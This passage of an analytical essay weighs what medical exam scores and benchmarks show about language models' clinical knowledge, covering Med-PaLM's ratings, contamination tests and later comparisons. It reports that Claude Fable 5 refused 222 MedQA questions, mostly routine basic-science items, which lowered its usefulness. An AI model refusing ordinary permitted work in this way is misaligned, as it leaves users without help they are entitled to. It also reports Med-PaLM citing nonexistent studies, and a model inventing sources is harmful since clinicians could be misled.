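Med-PaLM did worse on one measure than Flan-PaLM, the model it was meant to improve. Raters found incorrect or inappropriate content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, compared with 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's. The researchers suggest that tuning made the answers more detailed, so they left out less but had more room for errors.

Examples from the study illustrate the trade-off between brief and detailed answers. Asked "What happens if listeria is left untreated?", the physician wrote in two sentences that most people with mild symptoms recover without treatment but that severe cases can lead to meningitis and blood poisoning. Raters considered this incomplete. Med-PaLM's answer also covered how listeria spreads, its symptoms and its treatment, but it omitted that mild cases usually clear up untreated, which is a large part of what the person wanted to know.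 In another example, Med-PaLM's explanation of how stress might cause nosebleeds repeated a point about blood clotting.

Raters found incorrect or inappropriate content in about 26 of Med-PaLM's answers, compared with 23 before tuning, a small increase that could easily be chance. Evidence of incorrect recall, a closely related rating, fell from 23.1% to 16.9%. Tuning therefore did not clearly change how often the model made errors. Med-PaLM still clearly did worse than the clinicians, since raters found incorrect or inappropriate content in only about two of their answers.

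Many of these errors were serious. In the preprint's breakdown, 10.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, or about 15, contained wrong content of great clinical significance, compared with none of the clinicians' answers.

These figures also show that an answer can agree with the consensus and still include a false or inappropriate statement. Since 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers agreed with the consensus and 18.7% contained something wrong or inappropriate, at least 11.3%, or about 16 answers, did both.

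The harm ratings are harder to explain. About 15 answers had wrong content of great clinical significance, but raters thought only about eight could lead to any harm. So at least six or seven answers contained a serious error that the rater considered harmless. Perhaps the raters thought patients would not act on the error, or they used "great clinical significance" loosely. Either way, the harm figure probably shouldn't be read as a count of dangerous mistakes.

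The lay raters found 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful and another 16.1% somewhat helpful, but they could not notice most errors. Patients usually can't either. Shekoofeh Azizi, one of the study's lead researchers, also told Bloomberg that when the team asked Med-PaLM to summarise a patient's chart or give clinical information, it sometimes cited studies that did not exist.

### How much 140 questions can show

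In the table, Med-PaLM's answers seemed no more likely to cause harm than the clinicians' answers. The rates were 5.9% for Med-PaLM and 5.7% for clinicians, or about eight of 140 answers each. With eight cases in 140, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 11%, so Med-PaLM's true rate could be almost twice the rate observed for clinicians, or only half of it.

The difference between the two rates is close to zero, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way (treating the ratings as independent). That is a wide margin when both rates are below six per cent. The researchers would have needed roughly 1,000 questions to narrow it to two points.

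Readers of the preprint could easily have underestimated the uncertainty in its figures. According to the preprint, its detailed tables include confidence intervals, and it gives the share of harmless Med-PaLM answers as 94.1 ± 1.9. But 1.9 points is about one standard error, and a 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide.

The same problem affects several other rows. Med-PaLM and the clinicians are too close to separate on consensus and omissions, and the bias result amounts to one answer against two. The clinicians were clearly better on incorrect content and on helpfulness to lay raters. Singhal and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the first study, later ran a comparison on these 140 questions that included Med-PaLM's successor, Med-PaLM 2, and called that comparison "largely underpowered". In their larger comparison on 1,066 questions, Med-PaLM 2 still did not beat physicians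 on inaccurate or irrelevant content, though it did on every other measure.

Only one clinician rated each answer, so nobody could tell if a rater was unusually strict or lenient. The confidence interval reflects which questions were in the sample, but not whether another clinician would have rated the same answer differently, and a larger sample would not have shown that either.

### The limits the researchers stated

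The researchers acknowledge many of these problems. They call the rating scheme a pilot, say that having a single rater for each answer limits their results, and describe the harm ratings as subjective estimates. Physicians often disagree about how severe a harm was even in hospitals, where the circumstances of an incident are known. The raters in this study had to imagine who would read the answer and what that person would do.

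"Large language models encode clinical knowledge" is also cautious about the consensus ratings. Medical consensus changes over time, so a model may repeat what doctors believed when its training text was written, although Med-PaLM did not often do this in the study. Consensus can also reflect past discrimination, and there is hardly any consensus for some groups of patients.

For the bias rating, raters judged only whether an answer contained information that was wrong for a particular group, such as advice that applied to one sex but not the other. Most of the questions did not mention any group, so there was little opportunity for bias to appear. The researchers say the result is not a full assessment of fairness, and the 0.8% figure does not show that Med-PaLM would treat all patients equally well.

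The evaluation was also limited to questions in English. Nobody used the model in a clinic, and no patient acted on its advice. The researchers point out that much of a doctor's work is getting information from patients and turning it into a plan, and a single written question tests neither skill. The design also put the clinicians at a disadvantage, since a doctor asked about ear pain would normally ask how long it has lasted and whether there is a fever. The researchers add that a model that diagnoses or treats illness could do much more harm than one that only gives information about a disease or a medicine.

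"Large language models encode clinical knowledge" concludes that Med-PaLM "performs encouragingly" but ranks it below clinicians. The paper also lists what a medical model would still need, including answers based on authoritative sources, a reliable way of telling users when it is uncertain, and the ability to work in more languages.

Outside experts made similar points on the day of publication in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study presenting Med-PaLM*. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, considered the rating scheme the study's most significant contribution because it was much more thorough than earlier ones and exposed serious weaknesses in even the best models. James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, also praised the ratings but said they covered answers to medical questions,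 not the diagnosis of real clinical problems.

### How the result reached the public

The publicity was often more favourable to the model than the study was, partly because of a mistake in the preprint, which gives two versions of the harm comparison. Its results section gives rates of 5.9% for Med-PaLM and 5.7% for clinicians, the same as in *Nature*. Its introduction gives 5.8% and 6.5%, which puts the model ahead.

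The *Nature* version corrected the introduction, but Springer Nature's press release, which appears in Scimex's *How well can AI models answer healthcare questions?*, still used the old figures of 5.8% for Med-PaLM and 6.5% for clinicians. The release called the two rates comparable, but journalists went further. Bloomberg wrote that Med-PaLM's rate was "besting" that of clinicians, and The Daily Beast's *Medical AI Chatbots Need Standards—but Not From Google* called it "better". With 140 answers, 5.8% is about eight and 6.5% is about nine, so the claim that the model was safer than doctors rested on a one-answer difference that does not appear in the published study.

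Another common mistake was to treat the consensus rating as a measure of accuracy. Bloomberg's headline described the model's clinical answers as more than 90% accurate. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google’s healthcare AI on par with humans* quoted the correct harm figures and said the model was not ready for clinical use, but also described Med-PaLM as more than 90% accurate "in making clinical decisions". The model answered general health questions and made no clinical decisions, and almost one in five of its answers contained something incorrect or inappropriate.

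Google's publicity was also selective. Google Research's project web page, *Med-PaLM*, says that the model writes "accurate, helpful long-form answers", as judged by physicians and users. The page has a section on limitations but does not mention the 18.7% rate of incorrect content. It also credits Med-PaLM with Flan-PaLM's exam score, a common mistake. Google had an interest in a good result because its parent company, Alphabet, funded the study and employed all but one of the researchers. The Daily Beast objected that the company had built both the model and the benchmark for judging it. That concern is reasonable, although the 18.7% figure, the least flattering in the study, also came from Google's rating scheme.

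ScienceAlert kept the researchers' caution, reporting in its opening sentence that the model's answers still fell short of those from human doctors. The Decoder's *Asking Dr Google might be faster and more reliable in the future*, which covered the preprint, argued that the researchers had been too modest, because Med-PaLM did as well as the professionals in almost all the tests. The percentages support that description, but on most of those tests the sample was too small to show whether the two were equal, and Med-PaLM was clearly worse at avoiding wrong content.

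## What supporters and critics conclude from the scores

Few people now doubt that language models can pass written medical exams, but researchers disagree about what a pass shows. Supporters think models gain medical knowledge as they improve in general, and they expect the remaining faults to shrink. Critics of the tests think part of every score comes from skill at multiple-choice questions and from having seen those questions in training. Other critics accept that the models have medical knowledge but argue that reliability and usefulness in a clinic are separate matters that an exam score cannot establish. These views can be combined, as when the Google researchers took their scaling result as evidence of medical ability and still ranked Med-PaLM below clinicians.

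### Knowledge that grows with general capability

Supporters reason that a network has to retain more of what its training text describes to predict that text better. Some of the text is about medicine, so a better general-purpose model should know more medicine even without specialized medical training. If so, Med-PaLM made most of its errors because it was an early model.

The 2023 scores fitted this expectation. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Med-PaLM 2, which was based on a stronger general model, PaLM 2. The Google team trained it further on 193,000 practice exam questions and 64 written answers, this time adjusting the model's weights. They also extended majority voting. The model generated 11 answers with explanations, then used them and the question to generate an improved answer. It repeated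 this last step 33 times, and the most frequent answer became the final one.

Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, almost 19 points above Flan-PaLM's score a few months earlier. GPT-4's base version scored 86.1%, only about five questions fewer than Med-PaLM 2, without any special medical training. This suggests that most of the ability came from general training.

Med-PaLM 2's written answers also seemed safer. The researchers put together 240 questions meant to provoke harmful or biased answers, on topics such as suicide, drug use and medical misinformation. Raters judged 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to have a low risk of harm, compared with 79.4% of Med-PaLM's.

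Exam scores have kept rising since the Nature study. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models in September 2026. The two best, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, both scored 94.7% on MedQA, compared with 87.0% for human experts. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, scored 91.9%. That is 24 points higher than Flan-PaLM, which has 60 times as many weights. Developers have evidently learned to fit far more medical knowledge, or far more exam skill, into a small model.

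Scores have risen unevenly, however. On MedMCQA, the Indian entrance exam questions, the best score was 83.8%, still six points below the experts. On PubMedQA it was 81.6%, hardly better than GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023. This result supports the Google researchers' earlier suspicion that PubMedQA has a natural ceiling.

A model's score can also fall for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 222 of the 1,273 MedQA questions. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as mistakes and 96.6% on the questions it answered. The refused questions were mostly about basic science, and the three other models in the study had little trouble with them. All three correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude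 that the model's willingness to answer limits its usefulness more than its ability does, which seems right for MedQA.

The same study included MedXpertQA, a set of 2,450 questions at the level of specialist board exams. GPT-5 scored 54.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52.7%, while Fable 5 was correct on 66.1% of the questions it answered. Supporters can point to the improvement between generations, and critics to the third of Fable 5's answers that were still wrong.

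### General-purpose models against specialised tools

If medical knowledge comes with general capability, general-purpose models should do at least as well as products built for doctors. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues tested this in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two tools that many doctors use. These were OpenEvidence, which runs on a language model and draws on the medical literature, and UpToDate Expert AI, a chatbot from the publisher of the UpToDate reference work.

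The researchers used 500 MedQA questions, 500 items from HealthBench (a benchmark of health conversations), and 100 real queries from clinicians. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores for the first two tests, and the journal's *Peer Review File* gives the doctors' ratings for the third.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (0 to 100) | Real clinical queries (1 to 4) |
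|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

Every general-purpose model beat both specialised tools on every test, but some of the margins on MedQA were tiny. Claude Opus 4.6 answered three more of the 500 questions correctly than OpenEvidence. Gemini's lead of 39 questions is much more convincing. On the clinicians' queries, the specialised tools did about as well as Google AI Overview, the free summary that appears above Google's search results.

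#### How HealthBench marks an answer

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create its 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 marking criteria. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria that are worth different numbers of points. A model replies to the last message in the conversation, and a second model decides which criteria the reply meets. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the score compares the points earned with the maximum possible:

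score = points for the criteria met ÷ highest total possible

Some criteria carry negative points, for things that a good reply should avoid. Suppose the woman who takes carbamazepine and the contraceptive pill asks about her headaches, and the rubric looks like this (the points are invented):

- names the symptoms that need urgent care: +8
- asks which medicines she takes: +5
- uses plain language: +3
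- tells her she has no need to see a doctor: −6

A reply that names the urgent symptoms in plain language earns 11 of 16 points, or 69%. If it also tells the patient not to bother seeing a doctor, its score falls to 5 points, or 31%. But even the 69% reply does not uncover the fact that she takes two drugs that interact.

Grading with a rubric can credit a good reply in more detail than an answer key can, but the score depends on what the rubric's writers chose to reward. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski reports OpenEvidence's complaint that one of its replies scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header.

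The choice of marker also matters. In the first version of the *Nature Medicine* paper, GPT-4.1 marked all the replies. One referee objected that OpenAI had built the benchmark, the marker and one of the leading models. The researchers then had the three models under test, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, vote on the marks. GPT-5.2 finished almost nine points ahead of the others on HealthBench, while Gemini led on the other two tests, so OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's benchmark. Such an advantage cannot explain the whole result, because Google's and Anthropic's models also beat both specialised tools by more than 14 points.

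#### The referee's objection about contamination

The same referee pointed out that MedQA and HealthBench are public and that the researchers had not checked whether the models' training data included them. The paper also had no new test set and gave no reason to assume that the questions were absent from the training data. A second referee thought it highly likely that the training data included them.

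The researchers replied by adding the third test. They took 100 anonymous queries that clinicians had put to a private GPT-based chatbot at their hospital, NYU Langone. They argued that no model could have trained on these queries because they had never been public. Twelve US doctors rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three doctors rated each answer without knowing which system wrote it. All twelve rated the general-purpose models higher. The systems ranked in the same order on public and private questions, which the researchers took as a sign that contamination did not explain the gap.

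The reply is a good answer to the question of which systems are better, but it doesn't show how much of Gemini's 97.4% on MedQA came from familiarity with the questions, because nobody checked the models' training data. The general-purpose models could also search the web during every run, so they might have found a question and its answer while taking the test. However, Okonkwo and colleagues gave GPT-5 no way to look anything up and it scored 96.0%, so web search isn't necessary for a score this high.

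The new test has weaknesses of its own. The queries came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT-based chatbot, so they may have been questions that suit such a chatbot. The raters often disagreed about individual answers. Their agreement was only 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, although their scores rarely differed by more than one point. The systems also did not differ significantly in how often their answers contained harmful content or hallucinations. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. If so, the gap in the ratings is weak evidence of which system knows more medicine.

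In the second round of review, the referee still distrusted a test in which AI models mark one another, and commented, "We are being played by the tech companies." The researchers agreed to treat the doctors' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

#### The dispute after publication

OpenEvidence and UpToDate both rejected the study. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study. The company cited data contamination and an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had earlier asked for access to its software to build a competing product. Oermann replied that he and his colleagues had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results. UpToDate objected that others could not reproduce the test because the researchers had published the rating scheme and sample queries but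 not the full set of queries.

A later preprint found that OpenEvidence beat the general-purpose models. But OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the doctors who rated the answers, so this result needs an independent check at least as much as the first one did.

OpenEvidence had also relied on exam scores when they were in its favour. Kucharski notes that in 2025 the company announced the first AI to score 100% on the USMLE, and asks whether anyone would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the tool had done badly. The question applies to most developers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, for example, explains that the company uses HealthBench to measure its progress.

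### What probes of the models' internals add

Supporters also have evidence that does not depend on exams. Researchers can probe a model by reading or altering its internal activity to find where it holds information. Khwaja and colleagues could change a model's answer about a drug's class by altering activity in its early layers, so the model was using the information held there to answer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only recognise familiar exam questions.

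These experiments covered basic facts, such as a drug's class, in models with public weights. They can't show how many medical facts a model holds or what share of them is correct. A probe may also find a drug's class only because the model inferred it from the ending of the name.

Research has found that a model's internal activity can reflect the strength of clinical evidence better than the grade the model states. Supporters can cite this finding to argue that the model's clinical knowledge is real, while critics can cite it to argue that users may not benefit from that knowledge.

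### Skill at tests and familiarity with the questions

Critics of the tests argue that a model may answer a MedQA question correctly by drawing on medical knowledge, by ruling out implausible options, or by recalling the question. The questions have been public since 2020, so they have had more time to enter the training data of each new model. Developers also train models on MedQA's practice questions, as Google did with Med-PaLM 2. On this view, rising scores do not necessarily reflect greater medical knowledge.

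The strongest evidence for this comes from a test that removed the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the same questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of licensing-style cases called MedBullets, first with the options and then without. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the free-text answers against the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 24 points.

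Some of this fall probably comes from the test method. An exam question with one best answer among four options often has several reasonable answers when the options are removed. Doctors would lose marks in the same way, though the researchers did not test any without the options. Even so, a model helping a real patient has no list of options, so its multiple-choice score poorly predicts how often it will name the right diagnosis or drug.

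The two models with extra medical training, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points. With the options, MedGemma 27B had beaten two much larger general-purpose models on MedQA. This fits the suspicion that training on exam material teaches exam skills. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with MR-Bench, whose tasks include choosing a procedure and filling in missing medication. Several models that had improved on MedQA through medical training did worse on MR-Bench than their base models. GPT-5 scored highest on MR-Bench, at 64.1%.

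The ranking of models can also depend on the answer format. *Medmarks* (2026) compared 61 models on 19 benchmarks whose answers a computer can check, and Gemini 3 Pro came first. On the open-ended tasks, it ranked below GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several open models.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for signs of memorization by giving models only the four answer options and asking them to write the question. For most medical cases, the options would reveal little about the question to a model that had never seen it. The two best models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time, and the weakest did so 9.3% of the time. The models that scored highest on the exams also produced matching questions most often.

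Contamination would help a model reconstruct a question from its answer options, but so would general ability, because a capable model can guess a plausible question from distinctive options. The researchers therefore compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could reconstruct with its accuracy on the rest. On average, the models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. If the best models did no better on those questions than on the rest, their overall scores would fall by only about two points. The effect of familiarity could be larger, since a model may recognise a full question that it can't reconstruct from the options.

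Tests that change the wording or the options of known questions check more directly whether familiarity with the questions raises scores. But the effect of familiarity would have to be far larger than this experiment found to account for the 27-point gap between Flan-PaLM and the best models of 2026.

Supporters and critics also agree that the old tests are no longer useful for comparing good models because scores are so high. In *InclusionMed*, the InclusionMed Collaboration (2026) screened 388 medical benchmarks and ran the eight most suitable on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It then dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the scores were too close to the maximum, and HealthBench because the models' scores were too similar.

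### Knowledge without readiness

Many doctors and researchers accept that current models know a great deal of medicine and care little about how the exam argument ends. But a model has no supervised practice behind its exam score, so the score does not show whether the model is right every time, whether it asks for missing information, or whether using it helps patients.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, partly agrees with both sides. She told Spichak that large general models often outperform smaller specialised ones, but that there is "insufficient evidence" that any of these systems will improve patients' outcomes. She was not surprised that doctors preferred the general-purpose models in the *Nature Medicine* study, because these models are more fluent and conversational. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, looks up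 drug doses in OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, and takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model. He doubts that anyone expects reference material to change patient outcomes by itself, which is a fair point about tools that only answer a doctor's questions.

#### What average scores hide

An average score can hide rare but dangerous failures, and in a hospital with thousands of patients, someone will receive the worst answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average. The models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

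In the *Nature Medicine* study, most of the problems doctors noted in low-scoring answers were omissions. The researchers sorted the doctors' 101 notes on these answers by type of error, and a note could count under more than one type. They recorded 55 cases of incomplete clinical content and 33 of missing safety information, compared with 20 factual errors and four unsupported claims. These proportions are rough because the notes were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards.

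#### Tests that resemble clinical work

Models do much worse at completing tasks than at answering questions. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests models in a simulated health-record system, where they must find patient information, take the required actions, such as placing orders, and document them. A task counts as solved only if the model gets every checkpoint right. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 31.7%. When GPT-5.5 tried each task three times, it succeeded consistently on fewer than a third of the tasks.

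The newest models also have much room to improve on difficult tests. InclusionMed's final set of five tests covers clinicians' questions, hard diagnoses, work in health records, medical computing and health-care administration. Gemini 4 Argon had the best average, 49.1 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 48.9. On administrative tasks, such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment, the best models succeeded about a quarter of the time. On clinicians' questions, the ten leading models had a median of 69.1 for communicating with patients but only 55.5 for clinical decisions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads a test of reasoning over long, fragmented medical records with 43.9% of tasks passed, according to Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*.

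Supporters answer that these scores are rising too. GPT-5.4 completed only 27.7% of the *PhysicianBench* tasks, and a single update to OpenAI's model raised that by almost 19 points. They can also cite HealthBench Professional, a harder benchmark of clinicians' own questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on it, while ChatGPT for Clinicians, which ran GPT-5.4, scored 59.0.

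GPT-5.4 scored only 48.1 without the ChatGPT for Clinicians workspace, so most of its lead over the doctors came from the workspace. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.4, also designed the benchmark. A model may outscore careful doctors because it gives better advice, or because the rubric rewards points that doctors do not think are worth writing down. Only evidence about what happens to patients could show which explanation is right.

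#### What researchers have measured

Until recently, researchers had collected very little of that evidence. Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a systematic review in *JAMA* of what 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024 had tested and how.

Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care. The most common task, in 44.5% of them, was testing medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions. Almost all (95.4%) measured accuracy, but only 1.2%, about six studies, measured **calibration**, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that is right 90% of the time is much easier for a doctor to use safely if its confidence shows which answers are likely to be wrong.

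The review stops in early 2024, before any of the models in the *Nature Medicine* comparison existed. Researchers have since built tests such as *PhysicianBench*, but the gap has not closed. Of the 388 benchmarks in InclusionMed's more recent survey, only 79 involve several rounds of conversation. None of the five tests InclusionMed chose mainly measures help for patients and the public, although millions of people ask chatbots about their health. Studies with real users are rarer still. In one trial by Oxford researchers, members of the public did no better with a chatbot than without one.

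### Where the views part

Supporters and critics agree on most of the published scores. They expect different answers to five questions:

1. **Do exam scores measure knowledge or familiarity with the questions?** Supporters expect scores to hold up when researchers alter the questions or write new ones. Critics of the tests expect them to fall sharply.
2. **Can a model tell when it is wrong?** If it can, doctors could check the doubtful answers and rely more on the others. If it cannot, even a model with very few errors needs constant checking.
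3. **How often do models give false, incomplete or harmful advice?** Supporters expect the rate to drop with each generation. Their opponents suspect that fluent answers make the remaining errors harder to notice.
4. **Does the knowledge hold up on patient cases?** Exam writers select the relevant facts in advance, while a doctor has to find them.
5. **What happens when patients and doctors use the models?** A better model should lead to better decisions if knowledge is what users lack. It may make little difference if people leave out important details or do not follow good advice.

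## Whether exam scores measure knowledge or familiarity with the questions

### Looking for exam questions in the training text

MedQA's questions had been public for about two years when Google tested PaLM and Flan-PaLM on them, so the models could have seen them in training. Google's researchers checked PaLM's training text and found no overlap with the consumer health questions and minimal overlap with the multiple-choice ones. They also argued that memorisation alone could not explain why scores rose so much with model size.

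Larger models may score higher because they have learned more medicine or because they have memorised more exam questions, so their higher scores are weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem. Given the same training text, larger models retain more detail, including any exam questions and answers in it. Counting the exam questions that also appear in the training text gives better evidence.

A small overlap would have changed the score very little. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the questions and gets all of those right, and gets a share a of the others right. Its observed score is s = c + (1 − c)a, so

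a = (s − c)/(1 − c).

If Flan-PaLM had memorised 10% of the questions and answered all of those correctly, its overall score of 67.6% would mean it got (0.676 − 0.10)/0.90, or 64%, of the other questions right. The table also includes the best MedQA score from Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests in September 2026.

| Share memorised | Accuracy on the rest if the score is 67.6% | Accuracy on the rest if the score is 94.7% |
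|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 94.1% |
| 25% | 56.8% | 92.9% |
| 50% | 35.2% | 89.4% |

Contamination matters less for a model with a very high score, unless the memorised share is huge. The best models of 2026 would need to have memorised about 84% of the test to do no better than Flan-PaLM on the rest. The formula assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the others, which may be false, and it gives no way to estimate c, the memorised share.

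Overlap checks give only a rough estimate. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a typical method to check that their new questions did not copy public ones, looking for exact matches and shared runs of ten tokens. A forum post that reads "old man, stiff, shuffles, better on an antiviral, so amantadine" has no such run in common with the MedQA question about Parkinson's disease, but it gives away the answer. The method would also miss a translation. Outsiders cannot run even this check on most commercial models, because only the developer can search the training data.

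It is also unclear what should count as contamination. A model that has read dozens of other questions about amantadine's two uses has not memorised the MedQA question on the same topic, but it will answer it more easily. Medical students also prepare with question banks, which is not generally considered cheating.

Nananukul and Kejriwal offer indirect evidence on recent models, which they asked to reconstruct hidden questions from the answer options. For every model, the largest group of questions, between 56% and 71% of the total, consisted of those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. Each model both reconstructed and correctly answered 7% to 25% of the questions. When a developer's larger model answered questions correctly that its smaller model got wrong, the larger model could reconstruct a smaller share of them than of the questions overall. This is the opposite of what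 one would expect if the larger models did better because they had memorised more.

Familiarity mattered more when the researchers removed the answer options. Without them, models scored 14.5 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, about twice the gap with options. Some of this gap may not come from training data, since a textbook case is easier both to answer and to reconstruct from its options.

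### Newly written questions

A more direct approach is to write questions that no model can have seen. Prem and colleagues had six leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, write very difficult board-style questions with five options each. They kept a question only if at least four of the six models judged it logically valid and medically acceptable, and each model wrote questions until 50 of its own had been kept. None of the 300 matched questions in MedQA, the other public sets or the official USMLE samples.

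The six models answered all 300 questions and scored between 85.7% and 91.7%. Five board-certified physicians took a sample of 90 questions and scored 85.6%. The models together scored 94.4% on the same sample, though the researchers counted a question as correct if as few as three of the six models got it right. The difference between doctors and models was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to detect a gap smaller than about 14 points.

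These scores are hard to explain if models mainly recall leaked questions, but the models also wrote and vetted the exam. The models acting as judges saw each question's intended answer and explanation, and rejected the question if most of them did not accept the answer. This removed some badly written questions, as intended, but may also have removed sound ones that the models would have got wrong. The judges rejected more than half of the questions written by DeepSeek's model, compared with about 5% of those written by OpenAI's. Questions written by a language model are also likely to follow patterns common in its training text, so a new question can still be of a familiar kind.

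### Taking away the right answer

Researchers have also altered existing questions so that a remembered answer no longer helps. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each ("Reassurance" in their printed example) with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, and 68 questions remained.

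A model that knows the medicine should be able to reject the three wrong options and choose the new one. The researchers gave six models both versions of the 68 questions and asked them to reason step by step.

| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
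| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns and are more brittle than one would expect from their scores. The two models whose scores fell least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only ones their developers had trained to reason at length. The comparison used only 68 questions, so the size of each drop is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 19 percentage points.

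I would expect some drop even from a model with excellent medical knowledge, because exam questions ask for the best of the options listed.

Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" can make the next best option look acceptable. The clinician's check was meant to remove such cases, and it removed almost a third of the sample. Models may also have learned that "none of the above" is rarely correct, which would be a bad exam habit rather than a gap in medical knowledge. The Decoder similarly notes that it is unclear whether such systems lack the reasoning skill or cannot apply it reliably.

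### Seven versions of one question

The six models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, but the weakness also appeared in models released later in 2025. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, made the same substitution in about 3,150 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the MMLU medical topics. GPT-5-mini scored about 90% on the ordinary questions and 64.1% when "None of the provided options" was correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 55.2% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 63.5%. All three are reasoning models, though the researchers limited the models' reasoning to save money. If about a third of these altered questions also lacked a clear answer, as in the smaller study, faulty questions would account for part of the fall.

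*ReMedQA* covers seven versions of each question:

- the original
- the correct option moved to position D
- the options without letters
- Roman numerals in place of the letters
- an instruction to pick the three wrong options
- the correct option replaced by "None of the provided options"
- no options at all, so the model writes its own answer

GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across the seven versions of each question but answered all seven correctly for only 58.0% of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 82.0% and answered all seven correctly for 45.6%.

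The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a model can't get all seven versions right more often than it gets the hardest one right. For GPT-5-mini, that ceiling was 64.1%, so most of its shortfall came from a single format. Its mistakes also fell largely on the same questions. If they had been spread at random, it would have got all seven versions right only about 30% of the time. It seems more likely that the model knows many of the answers firmly and others hardly at all than that it guesses afresh each time.

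Specialised medical training did not make models more consistent. Google's MedGemma 4B answered all seven versions correctly for 3.3% of the questions, compared with 6.3% for Gemma 3 4B, the general model it is based on. Small models often did better when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from a list, so multiple-choice scores may understate their clinical knowledge. Large models showed the opposite pattern.

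Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the inconsistency is probably normal variation between runs rather than an effect of format.

### Answering without the question

*ReMedQA* also tested the three best models on the answer options alone, without the questions. Random guessing would score 25%, but the models typically scored between 40% and 50%. They could have remembered the set of options, noticed that the correct one was worded differently, or picked the option that is most often true in medicine. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

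When the question was hidden and the correct option was "None of the provided options", the three models chose it between 0.8% and 14.5% of the time on MedQA, well below the rate for guessing. This supports the suspicion about exam habits. Models seem to avoid that option when they can't see the question, which would exaggerate the drops that Bedi and colleagues found.

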